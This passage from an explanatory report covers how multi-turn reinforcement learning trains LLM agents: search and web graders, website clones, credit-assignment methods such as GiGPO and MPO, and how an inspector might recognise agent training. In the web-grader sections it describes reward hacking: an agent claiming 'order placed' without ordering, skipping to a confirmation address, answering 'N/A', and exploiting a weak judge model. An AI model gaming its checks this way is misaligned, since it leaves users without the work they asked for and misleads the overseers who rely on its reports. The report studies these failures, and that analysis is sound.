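Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared a small model, Qwen3-4B, before and after reinforcement learning on episodes. They used two tasks in which they could score each action individually. One was FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling through the ice, where they could calculate the value of every move. The other was a set of multi-turn programming problems, where they ran tests on the code from each turn. They put both versions of the model in the same situation, sampled 16 actions from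 each and compared the average scores.

| | FrozenLake | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Situations where the trained model acted better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| The same, just after an inserted mistake | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Tasks completed after a mistake, before training | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Tasks completed after a mistake, after training | 51.3% | 38.5% |

The trained model's individual actions were slightly worse on average than the original model's. On the programming problems, the reward for whole episodes rose by 0.331 during training while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097. The trained model did better after something had gone wrong and in the later part of an episode. When Zhu and colleagues cut the number of turns, its lead shrank, and on some tasks it fell behind the original.

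This is nearly the reverse of Kimi-Dev's result, where the agentless recipe mainly improved the first fix and added much less afterwards. The comparison is loose, since it sets a 4-billion-parameter model on small tasks against a 72-billion-parameter model on real software. But both results fit the idea that a model gets better at whatever its reward covers. Rewarding one response would improve that response, while rewarding a whole episode would improve the model's ability to recover from mistakes and finish the task.

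If that account holds, a whole-trajectory reward is fairly good evidence that a model has practised the persistence that makes long autonomous work possible. But a model trained without one may still be easy to turn into an agent. Kimi-Dev's final version needed only 100 demonstrations to match the base model's best result, and a developer could collect those outside any reinforcement learning run.

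Skills learned in episodes can also carry over to unfamiliar agent work. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports further reinforcement learning for Kimi K2.7 Code, a later Moonshot model, on 1,700 expert-written coding tasks. The model's scores rose by 4.7 to 20.0 points on six outside benchmarks, two of which had harnesses that were not used in the training. On one of those two, which consists of software builds lasting several hours, the model completed five of 20 tasks, up from one. That is a small sample, but the builds were longer than anything in the training. Mathematics training produced no comparable gain in Mistral's function-calling test, though the two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison.

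Agent training does not seem to help models much on single-answer tasks. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested SWE-agent-LM-32B, which learned from the same Claude sessions as Kimi-Dev, on writing single methods for Django, a popular web framework. Working as an agent, it scored 39.62 with a limit of 10 steps and 63.51 with a limit of 75. It scored 66.57 with no harness, which was no better than the model it started from, which had no agent training. SWE-agent-LM learned by imitation rather than from rewards, so the result may not apply to a model like DeepSWE. But it shows that a model can become a better agent without getting better at single answers, so single-answer tests could miss the effects of agent training entirely.

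## Search and web agents: checking an answer or checking the site

A coding agent's grader can run tests on the project the agent changed, but an agent that looks something up may leave only a short answer, which a grader can check like the answer to a mathematics problem. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models this way in *Search-R1*, which extends DeepSeek's method to models that use a search engine. The episodes have many turns, but the grader checks only the final answer.

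### A search loop with a quiz grader

Search-R1 prompts the model to reason first and to write a query between two markers whenever it lacks some knowledge. The harness stops the model at the closing marker, runs the query and adds the three best-matching passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia to the context. The model then searches again or answers. For example, if asked who was king of England when the architect of St Paul's Cathedral was born, the model might look up the architect, find that Christopher Wren was born in 1632, and use that year in a second query to find the king.

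In pseudocode, where B is the maximum number of actions:

```
function run_search_episode(question, model):
    text = instructions + question
    repeat up to B times:
        output = model(text), stopping after a query or an answer
        add output to text with mask 1
        if output contains a query:
            add search(query) to text with mask 0
        else if output contains an answer:
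            return text
        else:
            add a request to rethink to text
    return text

function grade(text, reference):
    if final_answer(text) == reference:
        return 1
    return 0
```

The grader is even simpler than R1-Zero's because Jin and colleagues left out the format reward. The model gets no reward for choosing a good query or finding the right passage. Under a strict string comparison, it would also get no reward for answering "King Charles I" when the reference is "Charles I".

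A developer could use the same `grade` function for a closed-book quiz, in which the model answers from memory. Jin and colleagues trained a model on something very close to this as a comparison. They applied DeepSeek's method to the same questions without a search engine, then tested all their models on seven sets of questions, two of which had supplied the training data. The averages for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, were:

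| How the model answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| From memory, with no further training | 18.1% |
| After one automatic search, with no further training | 30.4% |
| From memory, after reinforcement learning without search | 27.6% |
| With its own searches, after reinforcement learning without a loss mask | 34.3% |
| With its own searches, after reinforcement learning with a loss mask | 43.1% |

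The model trained without search still answered more than a quarter of the questions correctly, so a correct answer is weak evidence that a model searched for it. Training with search added 15.5 points. The table doesn't show how much of this came from letting the model choose its own queries, because the researchers did not report results for reinforcement learning with a single automatic search. The benefit was less consistent in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. Its average rose from 22.9 per cent without search to 30.3 per cent with it, but its score on Bamboogle, a set of questions that require combining facts, fell from 22.4 to 8.8 per cent.

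The last two rows show the effect of the loss mask. Without it, the update also trained the model on the Wikipedia passages, and accuracy fell by 8.8 points. But the unmasked model still beat the one trained without search by 6.7 points. In this experiment, a developer who removed the mask to hide the use of search would therefore lose more than half of the gain from training with search.

Search-R1's training objective differs from the one for a mathematics answer only by an extra symbol for the search engine. It is therefore little better than the grader as evidence of agent training, and the clearest evidence is again in the loop.

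It is less clear whether Search-R1 trains an agent in the sense that matters for policy. The model chooses its own actions over several turns, and it learned to search more often during training. But it only reads its copy of Wikipedia, without changing it, and it ends by showing a person an answer, as Karnofsky's tool does. A rule based on the number of turns would restrict this training, although the finished product is closer to a research assistant than to something that acts on a person's behalf.

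### What a web grader can check

A model can do more on a website than read it. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) includes working copies of several kinds of website, among them a shop, a discussion forum and a site for managing software projects. It has 812 tasks, each with its own check. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark that follows the same procedure, divides the checks into three types.

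A string check compares the model's reply with a reference answer. It may require an exact match, look for certain words, or use a language model to judge whether the two mean the same thing. An address check compares the web address of the final page with the expected one. A program check looks at the content of a page or the data behind it. In WebArena, it can query the site's database, call its programming interface (API), or extract part of a page.

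The differences are easiest to see in a single task. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, discuss a request to reorder a makeup removal kit that the customer bought in summer 2022. A person would open the order history, find the kit and click "Reorder". A developer could grade the task in any of these ways:

```
function grade_reply(reply):
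    return 1 if reply contains "order placed", else 0

function grade_address(browser):
    return 1 if browser shows the confirmation address, else 0

function grade_order(database, customer, kit):
    new_orders = customer's orders since the episode began
    return 1 if new_orders include kit, else 0
```

The model can pass the first grader's check by writing "order placed" without opening the shop. Asking for the new order's number would make this harder. But WebArena provides scripts that reset each site to the same starting state, so the next order might have the same number in every attempt, and the model could learn it.

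A model needs a browser to pass the second grader, but it may not need to place an order. WebArena lets a model go straight to any address, so it might open the confirmation page directly, unless the shop blocks this. One of Zhou and colleagues' real tasks has a similar shortcut. The goal is to find the merge requests (proposed code changes) assigned to the user, and the expected address consists of the site's name, the page and the username. A model that had learned this pattern could finish in one action.

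Only the third grader requires an order to exist. If the database had no such order at the start, one found later must have been placed in between. Zhou and colleagues use the same example, checking a site's state to verify that an order "has been placed".

Even then, another attempt may have placed the order. *WEBSERV* (2025) reports that in one of the training studies described below, many episodes used the same web server and could interfere with each other. If two attempts logged in as the same customer, one could place the order and both could pass. An inspector can rule this out only by checking that each attempt had its own copy of the site, or at least its own account.

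An agent can also pass some string checks without knowing anything about the site. WebArena includes some impossible tasks, such as finding a shop's telephone number when the site doesn't list one, and the correct reply is "N/A". A model that replied "N/A" immediately would get full marks on these. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave up on 54.9 per cent of the feasible tasks when instructed to stop if a task seemed impossible.

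Graders of these kinds mostly ignore the route the model took, since success depends on the final state or the answer rather than on matching a particular trajectory (*ColorBrowserAgent*, 2026). WebArena Verified, a revised version of the benchmark, examines the route more closely. According to *Environment Maps* (2026), it inspects a recording of the network traffic and treats retrieving information, changing a site and navigating as different types of task. The researchers found that graders without the full recording had passed some attempts that contained formatting errors or invented information. If a grader uses such a recording, that is good evidence that a browser or program contacted the site, even when the task only asks for information.

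### Rules, judges and live websites

Developers have trained web agents both with checks like these and with a second model as judge. *WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used WebArena's own rules to assign a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The model read each page as HTML, the text that defines a web page, and chose an action. The episode ended when the model called an exit function or reached the turn limit. A multi-turn version of GRPO was used to update the model.

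The researchers first trained their models to imitate 9,460 recorded episodes. They then used 647 tasks for reinforcement learning and tested the models on 165 others, a human-checked set called WebArena-Lite. Llama-3.1-8B completed 8.5 per cent of the test tasks before training, 20.6 per cent after imitation and 44.8 per cent after reinforcement learning. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B went from 6.1 to 20.0 and then 33.9 per cent. OpenAI's o3, which had no special training for these sites, completed 39.4 per cent.

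An earlier method, WebRL, used a learned judge. *AutoGLM* (2024) describes how WebRL created harder or easier versions of tasks the model had failed. These versions had no hand-written checks, so WebRL's developers trained a second model to decide whether an attempt had succeeded. In Wei, Yao and colleagues' comparison, WebRL brought the same Llama model to 42.4 per cent, a difference of about four tasks out of 165. The two methods differ in other ways too, but a developer could apparently avoid state checks without losing much performance.

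Small differences in WebArena-Lite scores deserve some caution. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) describes a human review of all 165 tasks that found a consistent gap between measured and observed performance.

Developers have fewer ways to grade an agent on live websites, because they can't query the databases of shops they don't own. In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that reads screenshots of real sites. The model had 13 browser tools, including `done`, which submitted its reply. It first learned to imitate 412 episodes from a larger model, then trained with reinforcement learning on about 2,200 tasks.

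OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged each episode from the task, the final reply, recent screenshots and a history of the model's tool calls and their results. An episode earned a positive reward if GPT-4.1 judged it successful and the model had used the required format. It earned a negative reward if it ended because of repeated format errors, and zero otherwise. The model's average score on three benchmarks rose from 39.3 to 52.0 per cent after imitation and to 68.4 per cent after reinforcement learning. A typical run made 43,200 calls to the judge, which cost about $545 in total.

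The agent's success depended heavily on the choice of judge. When the researchers used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small general-purpose model, the agent learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Its training reward rose higher than with GPT-4.1 as the judge, but its success on the test tasks was much lower. An 8-billion-parameter judge that the researchers had trained on GPT-4.1's verdicts worked almost as well as GPT-4.1, with an average of 68.3 per cent.

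This judge gives an inspector more evidence than Search-R1's grader does, because its inputs include screenshots and a history of actions, which a single-answer grader would not need. The turn limit would be more confusing to an inspector. Yang, Wu and colleagues first set it to 15 and later raised it to 30, which worked better than using either limit throughout. The average number of turns fell from 14.0 to 8.9 over the first 80 rounds of training, as the model learned to finish sooner. An 8-billion-parameter version trained in the same way scored slightly higher with 50 turns than with 30, so a model can benefit from more turns than it was allowed in training.

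Some developers use a judge even when better checks are available. In *OpAgent*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on a local copy of WebArena, using the benchmark's own test tasks but none of its reference answers. A judge model scored screenshots of each episode, and rules added small penalties for useless steps. Training raised the share of tasks that the model completed at least once in five attempts from 27.4 to 38.1 per cent. An inspector who finds WebArena's database checks among a developer's files therefore cannot assume that they supplied the reward.

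### Clones built for training

AI companies also buy environments built for training, which few outsiders can examine. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for Epoch AI's newsletter, from companies that build environments and laboratories that use them. They give examples of the copied applications, or clones, that such companies might supply:

| Clone | Task | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|
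| Airbnb | Find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates | The final answer |
| Bloomberg terminal | Find the five-year compound annual growth rate of several companies | The returned figures |
| Excel | Make a pivot table of revenue by region | The output, compared with a reference solution |

In the Airbnb clone, the model clicks on filters and types into search boxes, but the grader checks only the answer. It could mark a question about a printed list of apartments in the same way. The Bloomberg grader could also mark a mathematics exercise. If a company's revenue grew from $40 million to $80 million in five years, its annual growth rate was 2^(1/5) − 1, or about 14.9 per cent. A model with both figures in its prompt could calculate this in one response, but in the Bloomberg clone it has to find them first.

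The Excel grader checks something the model made, so it is closer to the tests in repository repair. But a finished spreadsheet doesn't show how many turns it took, because the model could have written a short program that built the whole table at once.

The clone is better evidence of agent training than any of these graders. Barber and Denain cite a price of about $20,000 for a copy of a website, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. A developer who only wanted to test answers about apartments could put the listings in the prompt for almost nothing. Paying for a working copy makes sense mainly if a model is going to operate the site. A purchase alone would not prove that a reward trained the model, but reinforcement learning is the main use. One employee of an environment company estimated that demand for reinforcement learning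 was 10 to 20 times the demand for benchmarks.

Price may become less useful as evidence because AI models can now build website clones. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) had a coding agent copy 149 websites from screenshots, at an average cost of $3.60 each. Human reviewers found that about 90 per cent of the sites' functions worked, but the automatic graders judged success correctly in only 76 per cent of the cases examined. One laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that many cloned websites are too buggy to be useful.

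State checks may become more common as the commercial market changes. Barber and Denain describe office work as a major area of growth, with tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. These tasks change a company's data, so a reliable grader would have to check that data.

### State checks as a signature

Suppose an inspector flags every training run whose grader checks something the model's actions could have changed. This test would give mixed results across the cases above and a hypothetical one in which a model writes a single program to reorder the makeup kit.

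| Training | What the grader checks | Flagged? | Several turns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | A short answer | No | Yes |
| Airbnb clone | A short answer | No | Yes |
| OpenWebRL | A judge's verdict on the episode | No | Yes |
| WebArena tasks that change a site | The site's pages or data | Yes | Yes |
| A reordering program written in one response | The shop's database | Yes | No |

The signature works best on tasks meant to create or change something on the site, such as placing an order, writing a forum post or editing a customer record. Developers would find it hard to avoid the signature on these tasks, because weaker checks reward a model for merely claiming success. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality in an environment. Replacing the database query with a string check would make the grader look less suspicious,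 but it would probably also train the model to say "order placed" when it hasn't placed one.

The signature misses every task that ends in an answer, however many pages the model reads on the way. Such tasks are a substantial part of web work. WebArena has a whole category of them, which includes the Airbnb and Bloomberg examples. The signature also misses training on live sites, unless the inspector counts a judge that reads screenshots as a kind of state check. Counting it seems reasonable, since screenshots from successive turns are direct evidence of an episode.

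The timing of a grader's state checks may be as informative as whether it checks the state at all. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) describes synthetic websites that give frequent rewards based on the site's internal data. Repeated checks of that data between actions are strong evidence of a multi-step episode, while one check at the end is compatible with a single step.

Graders that operate a browser can cause false alarms. *WebGrader* (2026) presents a grader that uses programs to test whether websites built by models work. A model could write a simple site in one response without opening a browser. An inspector who searched the code for browser automation would find it, but it would belong to the grader.

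The reordering program is a more serious problem because it changes the shop's data. Chow and colleagues provide the best evidence that programs like this can do most web tasks. Their system, Baya, writes a Python program before it contacts the live site. The program can sort, filter and choose between branches using data from the site, but the model that wrote it never receives that data. They designed Baya to resist instructions that attackers hide in web pages.

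Baya completed 77.8 per cent of 581 WebArena tasks, averaged over three models. Agents that chose one action at a time completed 66.7 per cent with a browser and the same APIs, and 55.1 per cent with only a browser. Chow and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of WebArena in which none of the tasks required a new plan based on what the site contained. An ordinary program would be enough for 81 per cent of them, and the rest needed a model only to interpret text. Passing WebArena's state checks therefore doesn't establish that a model reacted to anything it saw.

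This approach is less reliable for tasks like reordering the makeup kit. A browser agent can click "Reorder", but a program using the shop's own API has to look up the customer, identify the earlier purchase, create a cart, add the kit, supply the addresses and submit the order, and any of these steps can fail. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the step-by-step agent that had both a browser and APIs scored 69.0 per cent on the shopping tasks, compared with 62.0 per cent for Baya.

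Baya may also need more than one attempt. A coding agent writes the program and tests it against simulated replies from the site, using an average of 1.37 million tokens per task. If the program fails on the live site, Baya can rewrite it up to three times. For each site, the researchers also prepared by hand a documented set of operations, which most websites do not offer.

Still, a developer could use the idea for single-answer training. The prompt would contain the task and the site's documented operations, and the model would write one program. The grader would run the program on a fresh copy of the shop and look for the order in the database. R1-Zero's training graded contest programs similarly, but with hidden tests instead of a shop's database. Chow and colleagues only tested existing models, so it is unclear how well this training would work.

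Whether flagging such a run would be a mistake depends on the purpose of the rule. It probably would be a mistake for Cohen and colleagues, who worry about long-term planning, since the model writes one response and never deals with the consequences. It would not be a mistake under Karnofsky's distinction, because a tool shows its result to a person, while this program places the order. By that standard, state checks separate tools from agents better than the number of turns does, because they would flag this program but not Search-R1.

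An inspector who cares about turns can use the test for contest graders and trace where the program's output goes. The result can be borderline because developers already combine several actions in one turn. For example, OpenWebRL's model can click on a search box, type a query and press Enter before it receives another view of the page. A program that places a whole order combines actions in the same way, on a larger scale.

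## Rewards inside the episode: step checks and credit assignment

Most of the agents described so far received one reward at the end of each episode, and the training software applied it equally to everything the model had done. Some developers instead check individual steps, or divide the final reward unevenly among the actions. An inspector can't rely on finding code for this to identify agent training, because step checks are also common in mathematics training and many developers train agents without them.

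### The same update for one turn or three

GRPO assigns credit in the simplest way, by copying one advantage to every token the model wrote. Its designers intended it for single responses, but *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) notes that it extends easily to episodes with many turns. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls GRPO a common foundation of agent training.

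Suppose a model with a shell has to report how many orders a shop received in March:

| Turn | What the model writes | Tokens with mask 1 | What the shell returns | Tokens with mask 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A command to list the files | 20 | File names | 200 |
| 2 | A command to print the March orders | 40 | The orders | 700 |
| 3 | The answer | 40 | Nothing | 0 |

If this is the only correct attempt out of four, its advantage is 1.73, as in the earlier mathematics example. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-R1*, describe a training framework for agents and give a general form of the quantity that training increases:

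Σₜ Σⱼ mₜⱼ Aₜⱼ log π(yₜⱼ | context).

Here yₜⱼ is token j of turn t, mₜⱼ is its mask and Aₜⱼ is its advantage. The mask removes the shell's 900 tokens, which leaves 1.73 times the sum of 100 log-probabilities. A 100-token answer to a mathematics problem would give the same formula if it was also the only correct one of four. The two differ only in context, because the model wrote its second command after reading the file names.

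Cheng and colleagues used the same four algorithms to train a small model on school mathematics with a code tool, questions that need several searches, household chores in the text simulation ALFWorld, and purchases in the simulated shop WebShop. GRPO did best on the first three and PPO did best on WebShop. The algorithm used is therefore poor evidence of the kind of task a model was trained on.

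Copying one score to every token is crude. As *TRIAGE* (2026) points out, it gives a decisive click on a purchase button the same credit as a command that does nothing. Chenchen Zhang roughly estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is 100 times lower in a 100-turn episode than in a single response. Zhang later cautions in the same survey that no such multiplier holds in general, so the estimate is best read as an illustration of why researchers look for alternatives.

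### Comparing actions taken from the same state

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces an alternative designed for agents, called GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimization). Attempts at the same task often pass through the same state, such as the same page of search results. If they then take different actions, GiGPO can compare what followed.

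GiGPO first computes an episode advantage for each attempt, as GRPO does. It then looks through all the attempts for repeated environment states and puts the actions taken from each state into a group. Each action receives a discounted return,

Rₜ = Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ rₖ,

which adds up the rewards rₖ from step t onwards and counts later ones for less. The action's step advantage, Aˢ, is its return minus the group's average, which the software may also divide by the standard deviation. The total is

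A = Aᴱ + ω·Aˢ,

where Aᴱ is the episode advantage and ω sets the weight of the step advantage. Feng and colleagues used ω = 1 and γ = 0.95.

They illustrate the method with two attempts to buy something in WebShop. In the first, the model reaches the results page and clicks on the second item, which is wrong. It goes back, clicks on the first item, which is right, and buys it. In the second attempt, the model clicks "Next page" and never finds the item. The two attempts contain three actions from the results page. With a reward of 1 for a successful purchase and no division by the standard deviation, the numbers are:

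| Action from the results page | Discounted return | Step advantage | Episode advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click on the wrong item | 0.95³ = 0.857 | +0.255 | +0.5 | +0.755 |
| Click on the right item | 0.950 | +0.348 | +0.5 | +0.848 |
| Click "Next page" | 0 | −0.602 | −0.5 | −1.102 |

GRPO would give +0.5 to both clicks in the successful attempt. GiGPO ranks the right item above the wrong one, but still reinforces the wrong click because the model recovered from it.

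The step comparison made a clear difference in Feng and colleagues' experiments. These are the success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, with the trained results averaged over three runs:

| | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.8% | 7.8% |
| GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO, without dividing by the standard deviation | 90.2% | 75.2% |

The comparison requires no extra episodes and added about half a second to a six-minute training iteration. More than 65 per cent of the states in ALFWorld occurred more than once. With no repeated states, the method reduces to GRPO, so it would probably help less in a large software project, where small differences between files could make nearly every state unique.

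Use of GiGPO would be strong evidence of agent training, because its code has to identify environment states. A developer would also have no reason to use it for single answers. Every attempt at a mathematics problem starts from the same prompt and takes one step, so the step group would be the same as the episode group. With ω = 1, GiGPO would double GRPO's advantages.

Other methods are just as specific to agents. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) uses the syntax of shell commands to calculate credit. *TRIAGE* sorts the segments of an episode by role, such as exploration or a step that undoes progress, and assigns credit by different rules for each role. An inspector who found either method would still need to check that the run used it, since training libraries often include several methods and a setting determines which one runs.

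### Rewards for individual turns

GiGPO still gets all its information about success from the end of the episode. A developer can also check the steps along the way. In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer trivia questions in exactly two turns, a Wikipedia search followed by an answer. The final checks gave 1 for a correct answer and up to 0.2 for the answer's format. The checks on the search gave up to 0.2 for using the tool properly and up to 0.5 for what the search found.

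They compared three ways of using these checks with GRPO:

| Reward | Score for correct answers |
|---|---|
| Final checks only | 0 |
| All checks added into one score for the episode | 0.335 |
| Separate credit for each turn | 0.501 |

With only the final checks, the model failed even to use the search tool. Search-R1 did learn to search from a reward for the final answer alone, so this result isn't general. But the difference between the last two rows suggests that where the training software applies a check can matter, as well as whether it applies one.

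With separate credit, the answer's tokens receive the final advantage, A₂. The search's tokens receive A₁ + αA₂, where A₁ compares the search with the other attempts' searches and α is between 0 and 1. Suppose a model makes a good search and then misreads the result, so A₁ = 1 and A₂ = −1. If α is 0.5, the search's tokens get +0.5 and the answer's tokens get −1. Under the combined score, both would get the same value.

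The coefficient α also affects the optimization horizon. At α = 0, the software would train the search only on its own check, so the model would have no incentive to search in ways that help the next turn. Per-turn rewards are therefore good evidence that the episodes had several turns, but an inspector who shares Cohen's worry about long-term planning would also need to know α.

The method becomes impractical in long episodes because it requires a new group of attempts from every turn. With groups of eight, two turns require eight episodes, but five turns require 8⁴, or 4,096. Every attempt must also have the same number of turns. Wei, Zeng and colleagues developed a version based on PPO as well.

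Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, used a simpler arrangement for text games and programming. They placed each turn's reward on the token that ended the turn and gave the turn's other tokens zero reward. They found that frequent rewards sped up learning, but final performance and stability depended heavily on the algorithm. A saved training record with rewards at the ends of several turns would be easy to recognise.

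### Credit that fades by the turn

A developer can also assign credit to each turn without writing any checks. PPO's second model, the critic, predicts the final reward from a partly finished episode. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined how these predictions varied while they trained a search agent. In the median episode, 89.5 per cent of the variation was between turns rather than within them. A plausible reason is that a search result is more informative about the chance of success than the next word of a query.

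Their method, MPO, credits each turn with the change in the critic's prediction from the start of that turn to the start of the next, plus a fraction λ of the next turn's credit. Suppose the predictions at the start of three turns are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6, and the episode then earns a reward of 1. With λ = 0.8, the value they used for search, the calculation from the last turn back to the first is:

| Turn | Change in prediction | Credit |
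|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 | −0.3 + 0.8 × 0.72 = 0.276 |

GRPO would give all three turns the same credit, but MPO gives the least to the first turn, which made success look less likely.

Discounting credit once per turn lets it reach the early turns of a long episode. With a discount factor of 0.95 per token instead, a change in the prediction 200 tokens later would count for less than one ten-thousandth of its size. MPO uses a per-token factor of 0.95 only to vary the credit among tokens within a turn, which leaves the turn's average credit unchanged.

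The results for a 4-billion-parameter model on two sets of search tasks separate the two steps:

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.3% | 33.9% |
| PPO | 40.9% | 31.7% |
| MPO with equal credit within each turn | 41.8% | 34.2% |
| Full MPO | 48.1% | 39.5% |

Most of the improvement over PPO came from varying credit within turns. Ren and colleagues ran each setting in this comparison only once, so small differences are uncertain.

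An inspector could recognise MPO by the code that finds turn boundaries and applies λ once at each. λ would have no effect in a single-answer run, which has no boundary between turns. The more valuable part of the method is less distinctive, because tokens within a single answer also deserve different amounts of credit.

### Step checks without an agent

In mathematics, step checks came before most of these agent methods. According to Chenchen Zhang, developers who trained models on checked answers soon had to work out how to divide one reward among thousands of tokens of reasoning. One approach was the process reward model, a second model that scores each step of a solution.

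A process reward model needs examples of good and bad steps. Math-Shepherd, a method from 2024, produces them automatically. It stops a solution after a step, has a model finish it several times and labels the step correct if enough completions reach the right answer. OmegaPRM, from the same year, searches the possible completions more efficiently by repeatedly dividing the problem. Both methods check partial solutions, but the finished process reward model reads only a single response that used no tools.

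These models can be exploited if the training software adds up their scores. A three-step solution with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 totals 1.9, and ten more harmless steps at 0.9 each would raise the total to 10.9 without correcting the mistake. PURE, a method from 2025, uses the lowest score from the current step onwards, so padding doesn't help. An inspector might find either rule in code for training a mathematics model.

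The method used to divide the credit is not a reliable sign of agent training either. For example, a Shapley value measures a participant's average contribution to a group's result over every order in which the participants could join. SCAR applies it to segments of a single response, while SHARP applies it to several cooperating agents, so an inspector should look at what receives the credit.

Format rewards are even less informative, since both R1-Zero and Wei, Zeng and colleagues' search agent had one. A penalty for invalid actions is better evidence of agent training, because the code has to check which actions are possible in the current state. In Feng and colleagues' training, for instance, the model lost 0.1 for an action that the simulated house or shop did not allow.

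### Returning to an earlier state

The most direct way to find out whether an action helped is to go back and try another. This is easy in mathematics. VinePPO, another 2025 method in Chenchen Zhang's survey, copies a solution up to a chosen token, has the model continue from there several times, and averages the results to estimate how promising that point was.

The text of an episode is often not enough to restart an agent from a point partway through. If the agent has deleted a file, copying the conversation up to that command will not bring the file back, so the developer has to restore the container from a saved copy. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* proposes PROVER, a method in which a judge model picks out important states and the agent makes fresh attempts from them.

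Chenchen Zhang proves that, without restoring the state or making further assumptions, a developer may be unable to tell from a log even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent called server A in half its episodes and server B in the other half, and always succeeded. Perhaps A would have worked in every episode, and B only in those where the agent called it. Always choosing A would then succeed every time, and always choosing B only half the time. But the log would look the same if B were the reliable server. The developer could find out which was reliable by restoring the state before each call and trying the other server.

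Code that saves an environment mid-episode and later resumes from the copy is strong evidence of agent training when the results feed into an update. Resetting an environment before each attempt is weaker evidence, since a contest grader may also start a clean sandbox for each program. Many agent recipes will not contain save-and-resume code, because restoring an environment can take seconds or minutes each time.

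The survey lists six such difficulties, which it calls diagnostics. Two researchers read 42 of the core papers in full and recorded which difficulties each method was meant to address:

| Diagnostic | Example | Papers | Does it point to an environment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition non-closure | The same command gives different results because of hidden conditions | 24 | Yes |
| Partial observability | A query returns only part of a database | 10 | Usually |
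| Limited replay | Copying the text does not restore a deleted file | 19 | Usually |
| Heterogeneous actions | An episode mixes plans, tool calls and messages | 20 | Often |
| Weak local verifiability | Nobody can check whether a search was worthwhile when the agent makes it | 32 | No |
| Agent coupling | One agent's message changes what another does | 7 | It points to several agents |

Weak local verifiability is the most common difficulty, but it is poor evidence of agent training. Only 27 of the 42 papers deal with agents, so at least five of the 32 with this difficulty must be about reasoning in a single response. The researchers also agreed least on this diagnostic, after correcting for chance. They disagreed on 29 of 252 judgements overall, even though they had papers that explained each method. An inspector reading unfamiliar code would probably find the distinctions harder to make.

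Of all 56 core methods in the survey, 35 are for agentic, mixed or multi-agent training. If developers used all 56 equally often, and an inspector knew only that a run used one of them, the chance that the run was designed for agents would be about 63 per cent, not much better than a coin toss. The survey also counts published methods rather than training runs.

### Graders that read the whole trace

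A grader can also check how an agent reached its answer and still give every action the same credit. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes two runs where an agent gives the same correct answer about some code. The agent searches the project and opens a file before answering in one run, and answers from memory in the other. A grader that checked only the answer would score both runs the same.

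AgentLTL is a language for writing rules about the sequence of tool calls. A rule might require a search before the answer, or require every file name in the answer to appear in some tool's output. Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is

C = 1 − (weight of the broken rules / weight of all the rules).

If a run breaks one rule of weight 2 and satisfies others with a total weight of 6, its score is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75.

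Elkoussy and Perez used this score as half of the reward when they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks with three to seven tool calls. The correct answer earned a quarter of the reward, and similarity to a reference sequence of calls earned the other quarter. On types of task that the model had not practised, accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and compliance by 17.5. The training algorithm, GRPO, turned the reward from many intermediate checks into one advantage for the whole episode. The clearest evidence of agent training was in the grader, so an inspector who looked only at the credit assignment would have missed it.

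The strongest evidence of an episode is a rule that connects one tool call to the result of another. Some of AgentLTL's rules check whether a call's inputs include values computed from earlier outputs. Unless the model could predict those outputs, it must have seen them before making the call. Rules that check only the names and order of calls don't require an episode, because a model could write all the calls in one response and a grader could compare them with a reference list.

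A harness can also apply the same rules without training the model. In another experiment, the harness blocked calls that broke the rules and warned the model, which improved compliance in five of seven models. As with the tests in repository repair, an inspector would have to trace the score to a weight update to show that the rules were used in training.

### Why presence and absence carry unequal weight

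Some of these features are rare in single-answer training, but many agent runs lack them too. Suppose 15 per cent of agent runs group actions by environment state, compared with 0.5 per cent of single-answer runs, perhaps because someone left a setting on by mistake. If an inspector initially thinks the two kinds of run are equally likely, finding the feature should raise the chance of agent training from 50 to about 97 per cent. Not finding it should lower the chance only to about 46 per cent. These rates are invented, but the absence of any feature that most agent developers don't use is likewise only weak evidence against agent training.

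| Feature of the run | If present | If absent |
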